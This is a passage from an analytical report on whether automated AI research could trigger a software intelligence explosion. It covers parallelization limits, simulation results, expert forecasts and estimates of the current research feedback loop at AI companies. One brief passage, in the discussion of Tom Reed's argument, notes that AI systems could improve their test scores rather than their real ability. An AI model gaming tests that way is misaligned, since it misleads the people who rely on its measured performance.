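The standard equation allows for some of this when λ is below 1. But it assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a factory that builds robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

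AI research could soon have enough researchers for this to matter. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Suppose they joined a company where 5,000 people had been doubling the software level every 4.5 months. The table shows how long the next doubling would take according to the standard equation, not counting any speedup from better software.

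| λ | 2 million researchers | 20 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.8 days | 2.2 days | 16 hours |
| 0.75 | 1.5 days | 6.5 hours | 70 minutes |
| 1 | 8 hours | 49 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1.4 | 45 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.4, and their central estimate of the workforce is 20 million. Together these imply that software would double in about two minutes, which is far too short to run an experiment of any size, let alone find out which experiment to run next. Chan and colleagues don't predict anything like this, and they cite Trammell in warning that the standard models may fail with extremely large amounts of labour.

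### A limit that better technology can raise

Trammell adds what he calls "parallelization technology" to the standard model. This includes any tool or method that helps more researchers work usefully at once, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at the same time. He also gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Effective research effort is then whichever is smaller, the research effort available or the amount that current technology can use:

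effective research effort = min(L, P)

Here L is the amount of research labour and P is the largest amount that can usefully work in parallel. If P is 100,000 and λ is 0.75, a company that expands from 5,000 to 100,000 researchers makes progress about nine times as fast. Expanding to 20 million does not speed up progress further until P rises.

Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
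- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The equation for software progress gives similar results, but the dividing lines differ because research labour in it grows only as fast as software. If the workforce is already larger than P in the earlier example, where r is 1.2 and λ is 1, the outcome depends on how much P rises each time software doubles.

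| Rise in P with each doubling of software | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11% less |
| 87% | 5% less |
| 78% | The same |
| 62% | 10% more |

Unlike a fixed generation time, a limit on parallel work therefore doesn't rule out a singularity. If P rises fast enough, the pace of progress can keep increasing without end.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a more gradual version of the same idea, which it credits to Trammell. In this version, AI researchers start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further increase in their number helps less. For example, λ might be 0.75 for the first tenfold increase in researchers, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. A thousand times as many researchers would then make progress 32 times as fast, compared with 178 times if λ had stayed at 0.75. If β were 0.6, r would fall from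 1.25 to 0.83 after the first tenfold increase, and acceleration would stop.

Trammell has no numerical estimate of how fast parallelization technology improves in AI research, and says that researchers have barely studied it. He also relies on judgement for his historical claim, which is that parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers or other inputs was the more important obstacle. If so, past data are of little use for estimating the limit, because research seldom ran into it. In his model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. He nevertheless expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and doubts the usual forecasts more on when it will happen than on whether it will.

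### Waiting for results and avoiding duplicate work

Even with many more chips, researchers could not run every possible experiment at once and choose the best result. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters, which would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

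Even sensible experiments often have to run in order. Suppose a project consists of ten one-day experiments, and each result determines which of three experiments to run next. Run in order, they take ten days. To finish in one day, the company would have to run every experiment that might be needed, 29,524 in all, and use only ten of the results. This would be a poor use of a fixed stock of chips, and it wouldn't work if each experiment needed a model trained in the previous one.

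Each experiment also includes calculations that cannot start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but Trammell argues that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each experiment. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same, so any speedup would have to come from better software, such as training methods that need fewer steps.

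Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. If 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 promising ideas at random, they will test about 632 of them. Ten thousand researchers would test nearly all 1,000, so ten times the workforce tests less than 1.6 times as many ideas. If they coordinated their choices well, the original 1,000 researchers could test every idea.

New copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records immediately, without the years of training human researchers need. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But identical copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to make AI teams more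 varied than human teams, but today's AI teams are much less varied.

### Faster researchers instead of more of them

Better software could also make AI researchers think faster, so the work would not have to be divided among more of them. A company can already get faster answers from a model by giving each copy a larger share of the chips, though this usually lowers total output. Suppose it can run either 20 million researchers at human speed or 200,000 at 100 times human speed, and only 200,000 can work usefully at once. The faster group would do 100 times as much useful work on the same chips.

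Faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. If a project takes 20 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for results, researchers who think 100 times as fast finish it in just over 10 days, about a third of the original time, and no further speedup in thinking could bring it below 10. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiment time to be the main constraint.

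Better judgement could reduce the waiting too, since researchers who choose the right experiment first need fewer rounds. Trammell lists research taste among the ways AI could speed up research without relying on more researchers. He adds that AI systems presumably won't leave to start rival companies, as human researchers do, and that some economic models suggest this would greatly help technological progress.

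Very large gains can still be possible when parallel work is limited. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy, so r is only about 0.3. It assumes that once AI does as much research as people, the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade. Technology reaches about 50 times its starting level by the end of that decade, which would take more than 300 years at the usual rate of progress. The paper assumes this growth in researchers, whereas in a software intelligence explosion better software would have to produce it.

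### Measuring the limit

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as improving the efficiency of NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Researchers could measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time and find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes. Fixing the time matters because improvements also get harder to find as the program gets better, and that slowdown would otherwise look like a failure to work in parallel.

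If a group of 10 agents and a group of 10,000 had the same number of chips, the larger group might do poorly just because its agents had to wait to run experiments. Giving each agent a fixed amount of compute would show how well agents can divide the work when compute isn't scarce. Comparing those results with results from groups that share a fixed number of chips would show how much of that ability a company could use in a software intelligence explosion.

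## How fast and how far progress would go

If r is above 1, progress speeds up, but r alone doesn't determine by how much. The acceleration could be too gradual to notice for years, or software could reach the limits of the hardware within months. In a study for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of an explosion by simulating AI progress from the day a company fully automates its research, with compute held fixed. The result depends mainly on how much software progress speeds up on that day, the returns to research afterwards, and how far software can improve.

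### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden use the same scenario as Forethought's interviews with researchers, with 30 AI systems for each human, each thinking 30 times as fast. They compare several estimates of the speed-up:

- The five researchers Forethought interviewed expected AI progress as a whole to go about five times as fast on average. If software accounts for half of all progress, software alone would have to go ten times as fast.
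- When the same people estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to 14, or 28 for software.
- Researchers in another set of interviews thought they would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. With some further assumptions, this implies a speed-up of 21.
- A simple equation gives 15. If labour makes up half of the research input and λ is 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and thinking 30 times as fast adds another 5.5-fold.

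They chose a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They set the median below all four estimates because weaker AI systems will probably make many of the easy improvements before full automation. The first three estimates are researchers' opinions, and the fourth comes from an equation that depends on weights Davidson and Houlden chose, so none of the four is a measurement.

The simulations use the adjusted computer vision estimate for r, which has a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so r is above 1 in about 60% of them. Another input is how strongly progress responds to extra labour. At the median value of this input, doubling the AI workforce makes progress only 23% faster.

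### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a reference point to estimate where software improvement would end. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that a company will need about 10^28 operations to train the first AI system that can do all AI research, which would make its training 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of 100 to 1 million times.

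Software could also become more efficient than the brain. The table lists their estimates of how much.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data than a person can take in | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only material relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints, such as slow signals between brain regions | 3 to 100 times |
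| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low estimates gives about 4 factors of ten, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the 14 to 10 because some rows may count the same gain twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 factors of ten.

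This is the least certain part of the simulation. The largest gain in the table comes from a rule that language models should be trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far too little by this rule, but the brain may not follow it. For comparison, language models' training efficiency improved by an estimated 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, a little over four orders of magnitude.

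### One run of the simulation

Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before automation. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling after automation takes 11.4 days. The length of each later one follows from:

next doubling = current doubling × 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. But r also falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit of software. The median estimate of that limit is 11 factors of ten away, which is assumed to equal 11 years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. If software supplies half of that progress, reaching the limit would take 22 years of software progress at the recent rate, or 88 doublings.

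| Doublings so far | Months since automation | r | Next doubling | Software progress compared with before automation | Years of overall AI progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 8 times as fast | 0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.06 | 8.9 days | 10 times | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 0.93 | 8.9 days | 10 times | 2.5 |
| 30 | 9.4 | 0.79 | 12.3 days | 7 times | 3.8 |
| 40 | 15.0 | 0.65 | 26.8 days | 3 times | 5.0 |

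Progress accelerates for less than five months, until r drops below 1 after about 15 doublings. The pace peaks only a third above its starting level, so nearly all of the gain comes from the initial speed-up. In the first year, AI makes 4.4 years of progress.

Changing the inputs gives very different results:

| Initial speed-up | Initial r | Factors of ten to the limit | Years of AI progress in the first year |
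|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 11 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 11 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 16 | 5.2 |

If the speed-up is 2 and r is 1.2, progress accelerates but barely exceeds today's pace. If the speed-up is 16 and r is 0.9, progress starts slowing on the first day, but AI still makes three and a half years of progress in one year. The second case would disrupt society far more, although only the first meets the condition for an explosion.

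The run with an r of 2.4 covers ten years of progress in under six months, and its fastest doublings take about five hours. Ord expects each round of improvement to have a minimum time, and Trammell proposes a limit on how many researchers can work in parallel. The simulation includes neither constraint. Either could rule out such short doublings, so the simulation probably overstates the chance of the most extreme outcomes.

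### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57% of runs, and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in 18% of runs, and within four months in 12%. They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%.

Years of progress here means overall AI progress, from chips and software together, so six years of software progress count as three. OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and about three more to reach o3, a reasoning model. Six years of overall progress is roughly a million-fold increase in effective training compute. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that this might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.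 On that estimate, a company that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million, all well above that level.

Allowing time for retraining hardly changed the results. When Davidson and Houlden let AI speed up research gradually over five years instead of all at once, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 18% to 32%. They think the chance rose because the gradual version uses a higher r and starts further from the limit.

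Nearly every input involves judgement. The starting value for r comes from data, but the adjustments to it are largely estimates. For the doubling time, Davidson and Houlden started with Epoch AI's figure of eight or nine months for training efficiency and shortened it to three months to allow for post-training gains and the value of smarter models. They also assume a σ of 1 between labour and compute, and a lower value could make both the initial speed-up and the later acceleration smaller. They describe the simulation as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its general result more than its numbers. They think progress could easily be three times as fast for a year and might be ten times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI.

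That is a middle position. Researchers at Epoch AI expected an acceleration to end before efficiency had improved tenfold, while in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

### Forecasts that ask different questions

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts earlier, when AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. AI then has to match the research taste of the best human researchers before it can do all AI research. The model ends at superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task by twice as much as those humans exceed the median professional. In the model, compute keeps growing throughout.

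In this model, a shortage of experiments soon limits the value of better coding, so an explosion depends on how quickly taste improves. If only taste improved after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would be faster than the last. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, superintelligence follows automated coding within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates are higher (30% and 60%), for two main reasons. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research and manufacturing, and AI researchers could switch to work that needs fewer experiments.

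*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, provides a benchmark for comparing the two models. The project's newer model gives a 38% chance that progress from superhuman coding to superintelligence would be at least as fast as in the group's median forecast for that scenario. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 20% chance of faster progress.

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median was 20% among eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 8% among ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting. These estimates include growth in chips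 as well as software, and they don't assume that anyone automates AI research.

METR then asked the participants to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. These medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

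Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about automation, and progress need not accelerate afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is about technology in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that they think AI will more likely than not lead to a century of technological progress in a decade.

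| Forecast | Question | Compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | After full automation, will AI make at least 3 years of progress in one year? | Fixed | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | The same, for at least 10 years of progress | Fixed | About 20% |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's inputs | Will superintelligence follow automated coding within 1 year? Within 3? | Growing | 26%, 43% |
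| Lifland's own view | The same | Growing | 30%, 60% |
| METR, experts | Before 2029, will effective compute grow as much in 2 years as it did in 6? | Growing | 20% |
| METR, superforecasters | The same | Growing | 8% |
| Clark | By the end of 2028, will an AI system be able to build its own successor? | Not specified | 60% |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | Will AI lead to a century of technological progress in a decade? | Growing | Over 50% |

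The 60% from Davidson and Houlden and the 8% from the superforecasters don't necessarily conflict, because someone could expect a large acceleration after full automation but doubt that companies will reach full automation before 2029. Forecasts of when they will reach it are also unstable. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Project's model includes an uncertain number that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it can move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months of the model's release.

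### What would accelerate?

The participants in METR's survey disagreed much more about the consequences of faster AI progress than about whether it would happen. They estimated the chance of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for the events, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each one. Assuming that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast didn't close the gap between the groups. Many superforecasters thought that technical and physical barriers, or human intervention, would prevent such large effects.

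Cunningham and colleagues suggest analysing this disagreement by separating narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow abilities feed back into AI research. Progress in algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while AI got better at medicine or management no faster than before.

Whether broad abilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency:

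growth of broad ability = gain per 1% of efficiency × growth of efficiency

Algorithms could improve faster and faster without broad ability growing any faster. Suppose efficiency grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 40% in the one after, while each 1% of efficiency adds 1% to broad ability in the first month, 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third. Broad ability then grows 10% every month. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each 1% of efficiency could shrink if AI has enough data to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work.

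They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably cover software, games, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer, and leave messier fields behind. They add that it could spread if a system trying only to raise its benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning while in use, because either would help in many other fields.

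Tom Reed doubts that automated research alone would lead to such general ability. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have no way for their models to practise most jobs. A model can learn programming from examples of the work itself because the internet contains programs, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning a job from these to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

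A method that learns from fewer examples can't help if there are none. Reed also doesn't think simulation can supply the missing examples. AI systems would need to know what success looks like in a job they don't yet understand, and they could end up improving their test scores rather than their ability to do the job. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company learns whether customers want a product by offering it to them.

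Reed also doubts that AI could invent a general method of learning before it leaves the data centre, because it would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one. This seems too strong, because programming, mathematics and AI research already provide varied problems. A method that works on all of them might work elsewhere, though this is an open question. Reed admits that he makes some of his claims flippantly.

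Reed's argument is strongest for an AI system that improves in isolation. A company that sells its models widely can learn from millions of tasks at once, so it could quickly improve at work that gives fast feedback, such as customer support. More copies wouldn't speed up learning in work whose results take years to appear, such as running a large company. If he is right, three years of AI progress in one year could mean three years of progress in AI research but much less in other fields. Davidson and Houlden's simulation can't distinguish these cases, because it represents ability at AI research by a single number.

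### When compute grows too

The simulation also assumes that the company never gets more chips. Davidson and colleagues drop this assumption in a model where research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. For example, better software could help design better chips, which would then run more AI researchers. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

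Software and chip improvements can together make progress accelerate even when neither could do so alone. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency 0.7 times and the computing power of each chip 0.5 times. If the chips stay fixed, r is 0.7 and progress fades. But if AI improves both, and the company can replace its chips immediately, the research labour it can run doubles 1.2 times, a 2.3-fold increase. Progress then accelerates because research labour grows by more than the doubling of effort that produced the improvements.

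More capable AI earns more money, which its developer can spend on chips, creating another loop, an economic one. Cunningham and colleagues adapt Davidson and colleagues' condition to show that an explosion occurs when the strengths of the software and economic loops add up to more than 1. Their condition assumes that investment rises in proportion to output. In the table's example, 1% more capability raises output by 0.3%.

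| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better software does more research | r | 0.60 |
| Output pays for larger training runs, which raise capability in proportion | 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |
| Output pays for more experiments and AI researchers; 1% more of this compute adds 0.4% to software progress | 0.3 × 0.4, with β at 1 | 0.12 |
| Total | | 1.02 |

The total is just above 1, so progress accelerates even though r is only 0.6. If 1% more capability raised output by only 0.2%, the total would be 0.88 and growth would slow.

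Nobody has a good estimate of this effect for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their companies in the previous three years. The loop can also work within a single AI company that uses its revenue to buy chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening. This loop depends on abilities that customers will pay for, so it would be weaker if progress sped up only in narrow abilities.

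Davidson and colleagues' simulation reached a singularity within six years. They found that this can happen even if AI can't yet do some tasks, as long as it takes them over fast enough.

An explosion that depends on hardware or income would probably be slower than one driven by software alone. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the hardware and income loops may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, 2.6 times as much as in 2024. AI computing power could grow much faster than data centre capacity, since chips are becoming more efficient and AI could take a larger share of it.

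Public opposition could slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would weaken the loops that need new hardware, but a software loop could still run on chips that companies had already installed.

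## How strong the feedback loop is in AI companies today

The simulations start when AI takes over all research, which hasn't happened at any company. But AI companies already do much of their research with AI, and some publish figures on how much it helps. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself. They concluded that it probably can't, though it seems to be getting stronger.

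### Three factors

Their condition follows an improvement once round the loop:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first factor is r, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Research effort combines people, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The second is the percentage increase in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable. The third is the percentage increase in AI capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

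The simple equation for software progress has the same structure. It assumes that doubling the software level doubles research labour, so the second and third factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Researchers can estimate those two factors separately to test the condition while people still do part of the work.

### The calibration

Capability needs a unit, and Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. A point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues treat the index as the logarithm of capability, so the second factor becomes the percentage rise in research effort per index point. The calculation is:

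1. By the estimate they use, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at leading companies and the supply of AI chips have each grown roughly threefold a year too, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.
2. Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher, which is 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
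3. The condition is then 1 × 6.5 × (rise in research effort per point) > 1. Each point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Nobody has measured how much research effort rises per point, so this estimate relies on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. If research effort also rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the same 16 points.

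If researchers put in 1% more effort, algorithms become 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the index. Each point adds 9% to research effort, so effort rises by about another 0.56%. The next round adds 0.32%, and the effect dies out. The strength of the loop is the product of the three factors, 0.56.

### How easily the answer could change

The 9% is an average since February 2025, but the condition depends on the return from the next point. If AI had given almost no help over the first eight points and all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the recent return would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

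Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it describes only labour. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, making everyone four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% for each of the 16 points. The survey also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count those points.

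The threshold depends just as much on r. In every row of the table, research effort grows threefold a year. Only the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency varies, based on other published estimates.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

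The last row uses Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, under which a return of 9% per point would already be enough. This holds only if research effort kept growing threefold a year, but it may have grown faster as companies ran more AI researchers. Scale-dependent innovations could also make better algorithms worth less than the same increase in compute. The third factor would then be below 6.5 on a fixed stock of chips, which would raise the threshold.

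The index is also too imprecise to measure the effect of a single point. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with an uncertainty interval of about 151.5 to 158.4. With that much uncertainty, the one-point gap between two successive Claude models may not be real, though a 16-point gap clearly is.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate how much research effort rises with each index point, based on what companies spend. Older studies of how training and inference compute affect model performance imply that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the rise in research effort per point. Even at 30%, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending for the rise to reach the 15%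 threshold. At 15%, it would have to take up slightly more than all of it, which is impossible. No company publishes this share.

The TasteVal comparison of research taste gives a more favourable result, because taste doubles every 4.6 index points, a rise of about 15% per point. If research effort rose in proportion to taste, better taste alone would bring the loop roughly to the threshold. But people still make most of the important choices at AI companies, so much of the gain may not have reached their research yet.

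Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic has published the most detail. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure doesn't distinguish code Claude wrote under close direction from code it wrote alone. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this measures only the volume of code.

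The fourfold uplift comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output when using Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%, citing a paper that Favaro and Wright published for the company in September 2026. This share measures AI's autonomy, not how much it speeds up progress. If AI did 26% of the tasks instantly and people moved to the rest, research would go at most 1.8 times as fast in the task model with a σ of 0.5. The remaining 74% may also include the tasks that are hardest to automate, so extrapolating the rise could be misleading.

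OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, since compute that runs coding agents isn't available for experiments. But the figure measures what OpenAI puts into automated research labour, not how much faster its models improved as a result.

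### Why output and self-reported speed-ups overstate progress

Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. AI also makes it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would have done before. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the work was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

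Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of the research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 56% of a week, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even the amount of code only up to a limit. In this example, the amount of code could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that Anthropic's engineers now write much more code for each decision they make. Some of that code presumably tests ideas they would once have considered not worth the effort.

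Self-reports have further problems. One straightforward meaning of a fourfold uplift is that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judges a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed its questions. METR's earlier research also showed that people have difficulty judging how much AI speeds them up. In July 2025, it reported that AI tools from early that year had made experienced open-source programmers less productive.

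In a broader METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff may well gain more, since they have better models and use them more heavily. But a company's progress doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its workers do, especially if they wait for the same chips to run experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which draws on about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and AI agents' inference compute use. It also held about 15 staff interviews.

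METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, which was lower because it left out the newest unreleased models.

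METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, so the extra progress must have come from something else. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

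The pace of software progress may have more than doubled. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and training compute for leading models has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and compute kept growing at its old rate, efficiency would have to grow about 3.4 times as fast as before to double the pace of capability gains. This estimate assumes the index is accurate, but METR warns that it covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster.

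The assessment shows that self-reports and measured progress can differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said in October that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they come from informal polls. The 12-fold figure is easier to reconcile with a doubled pace of progress if labour has a weight of one third, because 12 times as much labour then raises research effort only 2.3-fold.

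The two polls could also bear on the three-factor condition, which is met when research effort doubles in fewer than 4.5 index points. If the 12-fold answers were accurate and applied to all research effort, the loop would be self-sustaining as long as the new model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. Neither assumption is safe, and the new model's score isn't public.

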